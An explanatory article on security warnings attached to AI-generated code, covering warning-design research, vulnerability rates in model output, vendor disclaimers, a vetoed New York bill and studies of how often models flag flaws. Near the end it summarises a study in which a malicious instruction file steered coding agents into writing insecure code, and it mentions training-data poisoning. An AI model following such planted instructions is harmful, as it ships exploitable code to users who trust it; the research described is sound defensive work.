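# Security warnings in AI-generated code and their effect on developers

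## What a security notice in generated code is meant to do

AI assistants that use a language model to write or edit code on request now produce a large share of new software. At Google, they accounted for about half of new code by early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Some of this code contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. One proposed remedy is a security notice, a message the assistant attaches to the code. It is usually a code comment, which is text in a source file that people can read but the computer ignores when it runs the program. The notice can be a standard line that appears on everything the assistant writes, or it can name a specific weakness in one piece of code. Neither kind changes the code itself, so a notice improves security only if someone reads it and acts on it.

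### A registration function, with and without a notice

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that registers new users on a website, and the assistant returns this Python code:

```python
def register(username, password):
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES (?, ?)", (username, digest))
```

The function lets users sign up, and a matching login function will let them back in, but it stores each password as an MD5 hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and the calculation can't practically be reversed. An attacker who steals the table can still guess passwords by hashing candidates and looking for matches. MD5 is old and very fast, so an attacker can test guesses quickly. In 2026 the security company Kaspersky hashed 231 million leaked passwords with MD5 and attacked them with a single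 graphics card. TechSpot reported that Kaspersky cracked 60% of them in less than an hour and 48% in under a minute.

Bcrypt and Argon2 are hash functions for passwords, and they are slow on purpose. Developers use them with a salt, a random value that goes into the calculation along with the password, so that two users with the same password get different hashes and the attacker has to work on each account separately. The German university RPTU, in *Passwords with 8 characters are easy to crack*, cites an estimate by the company Hive Systems for a random eight-character password: 59 minutes to recover it from an MD5 hash, 99 years from a bcrypt hash. (Neither function rescues a password like "123456", which an attacker will try first.)

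Nothing in the three lines above hints at any of this. A generic notice, which has the same wording on all generated code whether or not the code is flawed, might look like this:

```python
# This code was generated by AI and may contain security flaws.
# Review it before use.
```

A specific warning names a particular weakness in a particular piece of code:

```python
# WARNING (CWE-916): MD5 is too fast to protect passwords. Anyone who
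# steals this table can recover most of them within hours.
# Use argon2.PasswordHasher().hash(password), which adds a salt.
```

The number comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. Entry 916 covers password hashes that take too little effort to compute.

Research on warnings long predates AI assistants and mostly concerns product labels and workplace signs. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) reviewed two decades of it in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* and listed four parts of an effective warning: a signal word, the hazard, the consequences, and a directive for avoiding the hazard. The specific comment has all four. The generic one omits the consequences, and its directive doesn't specify what the developer should look for. Wogalter and colleagues also concluded that warnings work best close to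 the hazard in time and space, which favours a comment directly above the MD5 line over a banner at the top of a long file.

An assistant that can write the specific warning could presumably have used Argon2 instead, and that would usually be better. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* repeats warning specialists' view that a warning is a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove. But the developer may have asked for MD5 by name, or the new function may have to match a database of old MD5 hashes. The assistant may also be unable to tell what the hash is for. MD5 is still acceptable for checking whether a file has changed by accident, and a warning there would be a false alarm.

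### The steps between a comment and safer software

Wogalter's communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, describes what has to happen for a warning to work. A message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, find it credible and have a reason to comply before changing their behaviour. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes how any of these stages can be a bottleneck that stops the process.

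A security notice can only work if the developer sees it. Cranor would classify a code comment as a passive communication because it interrupts nobody, and the program runs the same with or without it. A developer who pastes in forty lines of code and tests whether registration works may never read them. When a coding agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files and running tests, it may be that nobody opens the file at all. Repetition makes the problem worse through habituation, the decline in attention to a warning that a person sees many times. Researchers have measured this effect with security warnings in other software.

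The developer then has to understand the comment. Cranor distinguishes between recognizing a danger and knowing what to do about it. "MD5 is insecure" may convey the danger but leave the developer to search the web for a solution, perhaps choosing another fast hash.

Whether developers believe a warning depends heavily on how accurate earlier warnings were. Users who have seen false alarms take the next warning less seriously, and a generic notice causes false alarms from the start because it appears on sound code as well as flawed code. Even a developer who believes the comment may not act on it. Replacing MD5 with Argon2 requires an extra package, a change to the login function, and a decision about existing accounts, so a developer with a deadline the next day may leave MD5 in place.

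C-HIP ends with behaviour, but software has a further stage, because the code may pass to other developers and reach users months later. The first developer may leave the comment in place and intend to come back to it. This is self-admitted technical debt, software engineers' term for a shortcoming that a developer records in a comment, such as a TODO, and leaves in the code. Or the developer may delete the comment as clutter and keep the MD5 line, so the next reader has no warning.

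Losses at each step add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps (seen, understood, believed, acted on, still acted on at deployment) succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it. Only about a third of warnings would then end in safer deployed software. Cranor cautions, however, that people skip and repeat steps. In a study by Visschers, Ruiter and Kools, for example, an on-screen warning got computer users to correct their posture, apparently by catching their attention, with no sign that the model's later stages were needed. A developer who knows that MD5 is wrong for passwords but overlooked it might respond in the same way, while one who has never heard of salts needs every step.

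### Three outcomes that studies measure

Evidence about notices comes from different points along this chain, and a result at one point does not settle what happens at the next.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Success in the MD5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Questionnaires, interviews, tests of recall | The developer noticed the risk and can explain it |
| Code handed in | Inspecting or attacking the code at the end of a task | The submitted function uses Argon2 or bcrypt |
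| Code deployed | Examining public repositories or running software | The live user table holds no MD5 hashes |

Awareness means noticing and understanding a security risk, as distinct from acting on it. It is the cheapest of the three to measure. Wogalter and colleagues thought researchers should ideally test every warning by whether people comply with it in real settings, but conceded that cost and risk rule this out for many, if not most, warnings. This is why many studies rely on recall, ratings or stated intentions. Greater awareness is useful, but it is weak evidence that fewer MD5 hashes end up in production.

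### Do developers catch the flaws themselves?

A security notice is meant to point out insecure suggestions that developers might otherwise miss. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that developers do not reliably spot them. In the study, 47 people, mostly students, were given five security-related programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 were a control group without it. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a task that involved adding a record to a database, 36% of them wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, compared with 7% of the control group. Yet on every task, the group with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average,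 than the control group rated theirs.

The study by Perry and colleagues is small, and the model it used is long obsolete. When they pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the effect of the assistant fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.056). The study is still directly relevant to notices because the assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation flags them as insecure. Participants had no need to open the page with the warning once the assistant had supplied working code. The paper recommends "integrated warnings", such as an editor showing a library's usage warnings when the assistant suggests it.

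Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger experiment with a different result. They hired 159 freelance developers to build part of a web application, including user registration, and assigned them to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The researchers scored each working submission from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, the trend favoured Gemini, and the sample was sized to detect a medium effect, so the experiment could have missed a small one.

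Password storage, the weakness in the MD5 example, showed the widest gap between developers with and without AI. To earn the point, a developer had to salt the passwords and hash them with a suitable function such as bcrypt, scrypt or Argon2. Among working submissions, 40.4% failed without AI, compared with 17.1% with free Gemini and 20% with paid Gemini. However, one participant reported that Gemini's first answers would have stored passwords as plain text. More than nine in ten submissions in every group failed on cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user didn't intend. Only four participants mentioned taking any measure against it.

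Neither experiment included a notice in the code. In the one by Jost and colleagues, however, the instructions asked all participants to pay attention to security, which is close to a generic notice. The average submission still failed about three of the five checks. There was no comparison group without the instruction, so nobody can say how much it helped, but it clearly was not enough. Participants rated the security of their own work between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, with little difference between the groups, so the overconfidence was not limited to people who used AI.

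### How often generated code is vulnerable

The need for a notice also depends on how often generated code is vulnerable. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models and 80 programming tasks. Across the models, about 44% of the tasks produced vulnerable code, almost the same share as in the company's first report. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did so on 32%. Veracode sells tools that scan and repair code, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. According to its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the company tested bare models with no security instructions, not agents or products with safeguards.

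Pass rates vary widely around the average. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives a pass rate of 87% for the choice of cryptographic algorithms, the category closest to the MD5 mistake, and 83% for SQL injection. The rate was only 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The registration function is a convenient illustration, but models now get that kind of problem right most of the time.

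Coding agents do no better on harder tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, in which an agent had to write the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the software should do. Hidden tests then checked that the code worked and replayed an attack against the running program. Six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. In one case, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own for a file-import feature and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests because its code would build whatever type of object an uploaded file specified. The researchers point out that a user who accepts code once it works would ship most of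 these flaws, and that "nothing in the workflow would warn them".

Wu and colleagues built every task around a known flaw and favoured difficult tasks, so these percentages don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Some of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which was in the test. Ordinary files often do nothing that affects security. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a study by Schreiber and Tippe, who found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools. That figure is probably low, because static analysis, which automatically checks source code for flaws without running it, finds only what its rules describe. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal used the static analysis tool CodeQL to look for twelve types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six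 of them, including poorly protected passwords, and the researchers had to ask a language model to search for those instead.

A generic security notice would be a false alarm on most everyday files, since only 12% of them have flaws. On security-sensitive work, where the figure is 75%, the notice would usually be right but still wouldn't show where the problem is.

Reminding the model to write secure code is an alternative to warning the developer, and it takes less effort. Wu and colleagues reran four agents with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. A team could put such a sentence in an instruction file, which an assistant reads before it writes code for a project. The share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and by 16 to 17 points for two other agents, but by only about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So the models could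 write more secure code than they did by default, and the reminder brought some of that improvement without requiring developers to read anything. More than half of the tasks still ended in failure. The reminder helped least with flaws that depend on how people will use the software, such as which data a response should withhold. A model that misses such a flaw even when asked to look for it is unlikely to write a specific warning about it.

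## Proposed and existing notices, and how they are designed

A team can use the same instruction file to ask an AI assistant for secure code and for security comments. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) offers sample wording for both in a guide it published that August. The sample has about fifty sentences, which developers can copy into the instruction files of assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Most are instructions for writing safer code, such as using industry-standard libraries to handle passwords, and two are requests for notices.

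One tells the assistant to include "comments or TODOs in code suggesting security reviews for complex logic", and to note any third-party component that might need an update or audit later. The other covers placeholder code, which stands in for a part that nobody has written yet. The assistant should mark it for security review before deployment. A comment that follows the first instruction might look like this:

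```python
# TODO: security review needed. This function decides who may
# reset another user's password.
```

This falls somewhere between a generic notice and a specific warning. It shows a reviewer which code to check without identifying a flaw, and there may not be one. The MD5 registration function would probably get no comment, because its three lines are neither complex nor a placeholder. Many serious mistakes are that short, so complexity is a poor guide to where warnings belong.

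OpenSSF says its recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature, and invites people to experiment. It cites little literature to support the comments. The guide quotes two sources on marking code, the software company FOSSA and a report by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, but both passages are about telling AI-written code from human-written code. Neither reports a test of comments that ask for a review. OpenSSF has better support for its advice to have the assistant look for problems in its own answer and then improve it. The guide quotes an experiment by Tony and colleagues in which this method reduced the density of weaknesses by up to a factor of ten. The assistant uses what it finds to rewrite the code, so no comment is needed.

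Longer instructions can also make the code worse. OpenSSF warns that irrelevant instructions make an assistant more likely to write unnecessary or even incorrect code to defend against attacks that can't happen.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, has fourteen sections of advice, none of which recommends warning comments. It instead recommends controls that do not depend on somebody noticing a line of text, such as automated checks that stop a build when a package has a known vulnerability, and mandatory human approval before new code joins the project. These controls suit coding agents because, as OWASP notes, many developers automatically accept every action an agent takes.

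OWASP considers instruction files a security risk because an outside contributor, or the agent itself, can change one and so influence everything the assistant writes afterwards. Deleting one line would stop the comments that OpenSSF asks for, without an error message. OWASP therefore wants teams to review changes to these files as strictly as changes to the system that builds and deploys the software.

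### Labels of origin

*AI Coding Assistants* (2024), from the French and German agencies ANSSI and BSI, suggests that teams flag blocks of AI-generated code and document which tools they used. The agencies think this might help with security testing and be useful to outside auditors, for example during a product's security certification. After a poisoning attack, in which someone plants bad code in a model's training data, a company could also check its records to see whether it had used the affected assistant.

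A flag of this kind is a label of origin. It records that an AI assistant wrote the code, whether the code is sound or flawed, while a warning of a flaw is a claim about the code itself. The generic notice in the registration example mixes the two. Any editor could automatically record that code was "generated by AI", but "may contain security flaws" is a guess based on averages. Keeping them apart matters for credibility because a label of origin can't raise a false alarm unless readers take it as a sign of danger, in which case it fails in the same way as a generic warning.

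Labels that mark code as AI-generated are also a weak guide to where the flaws are. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, developers with Gemini wrote code no less secure than that of developers without it. A reviewer who looked only at the labelled blocks would miss flaws in the human-written code. Labels are more useful for tracing problems discovered later. If a team learns that a model version repeatedly chose MD5, it can search for everything that version wrote. OWASP asks for records with this much detail, covering the developer who approved each change, the AI tool and the model version.

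GitHub already labels code written by its Copilot cloud agent, which works on a task alone and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge changes that other developers can review first. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot agents, the agent's commits (saved sets of changes in the project's history) name Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author. GitHub signs the commits to show that nobody has altered them, and each commit message links to a log of the agent's session. The label is precise and automatic, but it is stored in the project's history, so it doesn't carry over when a developer copies a function into another project.

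ANSSI and BSI caution that an assistant's explanations, comments and documentation can be wrong or entirely made up, and can themselves cause security problems. This applies to any notice a model writes. A comment such as "passwords are hashed securely" above the MD5 line would be worse than no comment. Software can label code as AI-generated without analyzing it, but the reliability of a specific warning depends on how accurately the model has diagnosed the problem.

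### What vendors show now

Vendors' notices are mostly generic and mostly appear outside the code. Google's *Generative Code Assistance*, a help page for the Google services that link to it, tells users that they are responsible for how they use suggested code and should test and review it for "errors, bugs, and vulnerabilities" before relying on it. Google's *Gemini Code Assist and responsible AI*, which covers the company's dedicated coding assistant, is less direct. Its listed limitations include rare situations, invented facts, bias and weaker performance outside American English, but not vulnerable code. A developer who reads only this second page learns that the output may be wrong, but not that working code may be open to attack.

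In its *Application card* for inline suggestions, the completions that appear as a developer types, GitHub makes users responsible for validating each suggestion before they accept it and advises care with security-sensitive applications. Its *Application card* for Copilot Chat repeats both points. The cards list code vulnerability among the risks that GitHub evaluates, but they give no figure for how often the generated code is flawed.

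None of these texts is included with the code. A developer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion, or copies a function from a chat window, gets the code without the warning, which is on a web page they may never have opened. The next person to edit the file can't tell that there was a warning.

This kind of wording has been in use since the products first appeared. *DeVAIC* (Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori, 2024) quotes examples from 2023. Google's Bard chatbot told users to "use the code with caution", and Microsoft's Bing displayed "This code is generated by artificial intelligence. Review and use carefully". The paper objects that it is unclear how users can assess the code's security, because manual review can't keep up with the volume and many automatic tools need a complete program.

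They illustrate the problem with a short AI-written function that reads a data file using `yaml.load()`. The library's documentation advises using `yaml.safe_load()` instead for untrusted input, because an attacker can hide commands in the file. The snippet lacked its import line, as generated snippets often do, and three common static analysis tools, including CodeQL, could not analyse it. A fourth, Semgrep, analysed it but missed the flaw. A user who followed the notice and ran a scanner could have wrongly concluded that the code was safe.

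When GitHub's systems detect a flaw, they generally try to remove it. A filter on inline suggestions blocks insecure code before the developer sees it. The cloud agent checks its new code with CodeQL, looks for passwords and keys left in the text, compares packages with lists of known vulnerabilities, and tries to fix what it finds. For copyright, the user can choose whether suggestions that match public code are blocked or shown with a note giving the source and licence. An editor can evidently attach a specific notice to a single suggestion, but the card describes only blocking for insecure code.

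GitHub's closest equivalent to a specific warning is Copilot code review, in which a model comments on particular lines of a pull request. It may attach a replacement that the developer can apply in a couple of clicks. GitHub cautions that the tool can miss problems, report problems that don't exist, and suggest fixes that contain vulnerabilities themselves. The comments are stored with the pull request rather than in the file, so the people who decide on the merge see them, but few people do after that.

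### Attempts to make a notice compulsory

No standard, law or vendor commitment appears to require a uniform security notice in generated code. The closest attempt was *Senate Bill S934A* (2025), a New York State Senate bill about accuracy. As introduced in January 2025, it would have required operators of systems that generate content in "the form of code, text, images, and more" to display a warning that output may be inaccurate or inappropriate. An amendment dropped the word "code" from the definition, though "other digital content" could still have included code.

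The legislature passed the Assembly's version on 9 March 2026. *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, shows that the bill had been narrowed considerably by then. The notice only had to mention inaccuracy, and the bill no longer required informing users "consistently". The penalty had fallen from $25,000 to $1,000 per violation, with each user who saw no notice counting as a separate violation. The bill did not define what counts as a clear and conspicuous display.

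Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed New York's AI accuracy warning bill on 20 November. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that applied regardless of context. She was mainly concerned about free speech, because the bill would have put accuracy notices on art and fiction. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. Clyde Vanel, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, hopes for a compromise in 2027.

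The bill would have done little for code even if she had signed it. The notice would have appeared in the assistant's interface, where some products already have one. ChatGPT has one there, according to Campbell, while Grok's caution is in its terms of service. "May be inaccurate" also poorly describes the MD5 function, which does exactly what the developer asked.

California has legislated on disclosing the origin of content. The bill for the *California AI Transparency Act* would have providers offer users a visible label for AI-generated images, video and audio, but not for code.

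### The main design choices

Designers of a notice must decide how to word it, where to put it, whether to include a fix and whether developers can delete it. Each choice helps at some step between seeing a warning and deploying safer software, but also has drawbacks.

| Design choice | Step it helps most | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Generic wording | Seeing, for the first few times | False alarms and habituation; gives the user a duty without telling them what to check |
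| Specific wording | Understanding and believing | Needs a correct diagnosis; code without a warning may look safe; in public code, attackers can read it too |
| In the interface | Seeing, before the developer accepts the code | Stays behind when code is copied; no reader when an agent works alone |
| In the chat reply | Understanding, because there is room to explain | Stays behind when code is copied; easy to skip in a long answer |
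| In a code comment | Seeing, including by later readers of the file | Clutter; can be out of date once the code changes |
| In the commit or pull request | Seeing, by reviewers before the merge | Later readers of the file seldom look there |
| With a fix | Acting | The fix may be wrong, and developers may apply it without understanding it |
| Without a fix | Understanding, at most | The developer has to find a remedy |
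| Permanent | Still acting at deployment | Clutter, and delays whenever the warning is mistaken |
| Removable | Acting, if deletion marks the work as done | The developer can delete the warning and keep the flaw |

Of the four places for a notice, only a code comment can stay with the code when it moves to another project. This is the main argument for putting notices in comments, but it also makes clutter a bigger problem there. A caution under a chat box takes up one line of the screen, but if it is repeated above every function in a large project, developers have to scroll past thousands of lines to reach the comments that explain how the program works. A generic notice, if it is worth having at all, seems better placed in the interface, with comments left for specific warnings.

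Specific warnings can make unmarked code seem safe, a problem that generic warnings largely avoid. If an assistant writes ten functions and attaches warnings to two, a reader may conclude that somebody has checked the other eight, when the model may have missed their flaws. A notice in the interface that unmarked code is unchecked would help a little, if people read it.

A separate scanner can write the warning instead of the model that wrote the code. DeVAIC, a tool built by Cotroneo and colleagues, compares Python snippets with patterns of known mistakes. It covers 35 CWE types, works on incomplete code and takes about 0.14 seconds per snippet. In the researchers' own evaluation, on code from four AI generators, it was 94% accurate. Because each match comes from a specific rule, a scanner like this could insert a comment with the right CWE number and a standard fix, though it would miss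 any mistake its rules don't describe.

A scanner that can trigger a warning can also send the code back for a rewrite, as GitHub's cloud agent does. This leaves specific warnings for the weaknesses a tool can't safely remove, such as the use of MD5 in a function that has to match old MD5 hashes.

A team can also make a comment hard to ignore by enforcing it with an automated check. If the assistant marks code for security review, as OpenSSF suggests, the check could block the file from being merged until a named reviewer has cleared the mark. OWASP recommends similar checks for other events, such as an agent deleting tests or editing deployment files. Each false alarm would cause a delay, and developers who face many false alarms will look for a way to switch the check off. Copilot's command-line tool, for example, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a risky command,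 but GitHub notes that people who use its autopilot mode typically grant full permission in advance.

### Who is responsible for the flaw

Most of these notices also assign responsibility for the code, nearly always to the user. ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*, an archive's summary of GitHub's contract, states that customers owned their code and were fully responsible for anything they included from Copilot's suggestions. GitHub retired those terms in March 2026 for new and renewed subscriptions. Its application cards now call responsible AI a "shared commitment" but still make the user responsible for reviewing the output.

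OWASP also concludes, from security practice, that each AI-generated change should have a human owner, and that a developer who explains that "the AI wrote it" remains accountable. This makes sense because the developer knows what the code is for, information the assistant often lacks, and decides whether it ships. If nobody in particular has to approve a change, each person involved can assume that someone else reviewed it.

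The objection is that a vendor can make users responsible for checking code without giving them the means to do it well. The vendor can test its model on thousands of tasks and learn which mistakes it tends to make, while the user sees one answer at a time. A standing instruction to review everything costs the vendor almost nothing, and it can protect the vendor in a dispute even if it prevents no flaws. ANSSI and BSI also expect developers to check generated code, but they point out that AI lets developers produce more of it, so companies may need larger security teams. The agencies assign some tasks to vendors too, including selecting training data carefully and defending against hidden instructions in the material an assistant reads.

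The two positions are partly compatible. A developer can be accountable for approving a change while the vendor is expected to remove the flaws it can detect and to be specific about those it can't. A generic notice is hard to defend as a substitute for that work, especially for customers who can't read code and so can't do the required review.

The law may place the duty on yet another party, the software's manufacturer. According to Lawfare, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software-based products to design them securely, assess the risks and supply security updates for at least five years, while the United States has no such general rule. If a company sells an app that contains the MD5 line, it has those duties as the app's manufacturer, whichever assistant wrote the line. A comment in the source code would probably not satisfy them, since customers never see it.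 A specific warning could even count against the company, because it would suggest that someone had been told about the weakness and shipped the product anyway.

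## Measurements of how often AI models warn about insecure code

A developer gets a specific warning only if the model notices the flaw and mentions it, usually without being asked about security. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, measured how often this happens. They gave Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 the same 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Every question contained Python or JavaScript code that the static analysis tool CodeQL had flagged as vulnerable, and none mentioned security. Three of the researchers read all 900 answers to see whether the model warned about the flaw.

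One developer, for example, asked why a stray `%0A` appeared at the end of each web address that a script saved. The script also contained `verify=False`, which switches off the check that a website is genuine and so lets an attacker intercept the traffic. All three models explained how to remove the `%0A`, but none mentioned `verify=False`.

The developers supplied the vulnerable code themselves, and any warning came in a chat reply rather than a code comment, so this is not quite a test of warnings in generated code. The three models have also long since been replaced by newer ones.

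For half of the questions, Stack Overflow users had already pointed out the flaw in a reply. The other half had no such reply, and the researchers altered the code, for example by renaming variables, to make the models less likely to recognise it from their training data.

| Model | Warnings where users had pointed out the flaw | Warnings where nobody had, with altered code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
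| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 12.6% to 40%, which slightly overstates the minimum. The researchers suggest that the models did better on the first group because they had seen those questions and replies in training. That is plausible, but the flaws in that group may also have been more obvious, since human readers had spotted them, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the lower figures are probably closer to how often the models would have warned a developer about flaws in new code.

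The models warned about some weaknesses more often than others. They warned in 31% of cases where code wrote sensitive information to a log file and in 30% of cases where the source code contained a password or key. They warned about cross-site scripting in 24% of cases and about code that lets a user exhaust the server's resources in 11%. They almost never warned about path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended folder, though few of the questions involved it.

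When the models did warn, they usually explained the problem well. In the first group, 91% to 95% of their warnings gave the cause, compared with 82% of Stack Overflow users' warnings. Llama 3 included a fix in 88% of its warnings. Both models and humans were least likely to describe how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This information covers the consequences, which Wogalter and colleagues listed as one of the four parts of an effective warning.

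### Asking the model for warnings

Sajadi and colleagues also tried to get more warnings from GPT-4 by adding "Address security vulnerabilities" to the end of 50 questions on which no model had warned, 25 from each group. GPT-4 then warned on 19 of the 25 questions from the first group, but on only 6 of the 25 with altered code. It seems that GPT-4 could find some of the flaws it had left out, but mostly couldn't find those in unfamiliar code.

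Adding CodeQL's description of the flaw to the prompt worked much better, with results of 24 of 25 and 20 of 25. The comparison favors CodeQL because the researchers chose questions in which it had already found a flaw. A developer who has CodeQL's report also already knows about the flaw, so the model mainly adds an explanation and a fix. In four of the 50 answers, GPT-4 dealt with the security problem but never answered the developer's question.

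Before the main experiment, the researchers examined 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly by October 2023 and found 102 technical ones that mentioned software security. In 48 of these, the mention was specific, with some detail of how to implement something. In the other 54 it was broad, such as a reminder to consider "additional security measures" for file uploads, which is hardly more useful than a generic notice.

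ChatGPT was the first to mention security in 69 of the 102 conversations. Users followed up on the subject in 14 of those and continued without responding to it in 49. One follow-up asked for database code that prevents SQL injection. Some of the users who didn't respond may still have acted on the advice. The study gives no warning rate for real conversations because it didn't check how many of the other 3,692 contained vulnerable code.

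### Warning comments in generated code

In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write Python code for 150 security-sensitive tasks, using seven prompt templates. The baseline template asked only for code that did the task. The other six also asked for secure code, using methods such as adding the word "secure", telling the model to act as a security expert, or having it review its own answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote comments about potential vulnerabilities under all six, but not under the baseline.

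Ordinary prompts look more like the baseline prompts, which contain no security request. In the coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), no participant put a security requirement in the first prompt. An instruction file such as OpenSSF's would add the request automatically.

Tony and colleagues show that comments in AI-generated code don't always match the code. Some comments cautioned against hard-coded passwords in code that contained one, and others listed improvements that the model hadn't made. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often gave functions names like `secure_ping()` without making them any more secure. Tony and colleagues don't report how many snippets contained warnings or how many of the warnings were correct.

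Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 of the same tasks to seven tools, including the newer GPT-4o, without asking for secure code. Some of the answers still came with warnings, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!", so models evidently no longer always need a security prompt to write one. This paper doesn't give a count either. Morkonda and colleagues suggest that assistants put security warnings into generated code in a standard format, for example as comments. They hope this would make developers more aware and keep some vulnerable code out of deployed software, but they didn't test it.

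### How well models find flaws when asked

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the count of unprompted warnings with current models. In recent studies, researchers ask models directly whether code is vulnerable, and the models flag insecure code much more often than they did unprompted in the earlier count.

In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), Belozerov, Barclay and Sami asked models to find and fix vulnerabilities in C, C++ and C# files from shared ChatGPT conversations. In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 confirmed vulnerabilities. In September 2025, on a larger set of files, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 44 to 46 of 56 and fixed 42 to 44. Conventional scanners had already found all of these vulnerabilities, so the results don't cover vulnerabilities that scanners miss.

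Models can also recognise flaws in code they wrote. For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers collected 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, and gave each back to the model that wrote it. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The paper calls this a "generation–review asymmetry", because the models applied knowledge in review that they hadn't applied when writing the code.

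Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found much the same with current coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at places that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. When an agent reintroduced the flaw, the researchers asked the agent to review the code for bugs. On average, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of these cases.

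Both self-review experiments used only code with a known flaw, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Belozerov and colleagues describe an example of such false alarms, in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four types of weakness in a file with a single harmless line that prints a log message.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested whether five small open models could distinguish vulnerable Python functions from their corrected versions. In 72% to 97% of pairs, the model wrote the same yes-or-no verdict for both. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity ranked the vulnerable version as riskier in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best current models are far stronger and may well do better, but detection rates alone can't show whether they do.

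Coding agents sometimes warn about insecure code without being asked to review it. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), researchers gave agents a malicious instruction file that steered them towards insecure code. In its final message on one task, Claude Code said it had left out safety checks because of the file's instructions, and warned that a malformed input could still trigger the flaw. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. But agents wrote insecure code both when they flagged the file and when they didn't, and the researchers conclude that developers can't judge the code by what the agent says about it.

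### Why a model would warn and not fix

A model that can find flaws in its own code could correct them before the developer sees the code. The review-and-rewrite method that OpenSSF recommends does this, and it was the most successful template in the experiment by Tony and colleagues. With GPT-4, it reduced weaknesses per line by 77.5% compared with the baseline. Part of that drop came from the code being more than twice as long, but the total number of weaknesses also fell, from 109 to 38. Hard-coded passwords, which GPT-4 had sometimes pointed out without fixing, fell from 21 to 5.

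Some warnings take more effort to write than the fix would. Morkonda and colleagues give this example, which uses Flask, a Python library for building websites:

```python
app.run(debug=True)  # Set debug=False for production
```

Debug mode can let a visitor run commands on the server, and it accounted for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in their study. They suggest having the model write `debug=False` and use a comment to explain how to turn debugging on, so that a developer who never reads the comment still gets the safe version.

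Copying from surrounding code may explain why agents write flaws that they can recognise. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain the vulnerable code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, but the experiment supports this one, because the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. An agent that has copied a flaw should fix its own code and also warn about the older code, which still has the flaw.

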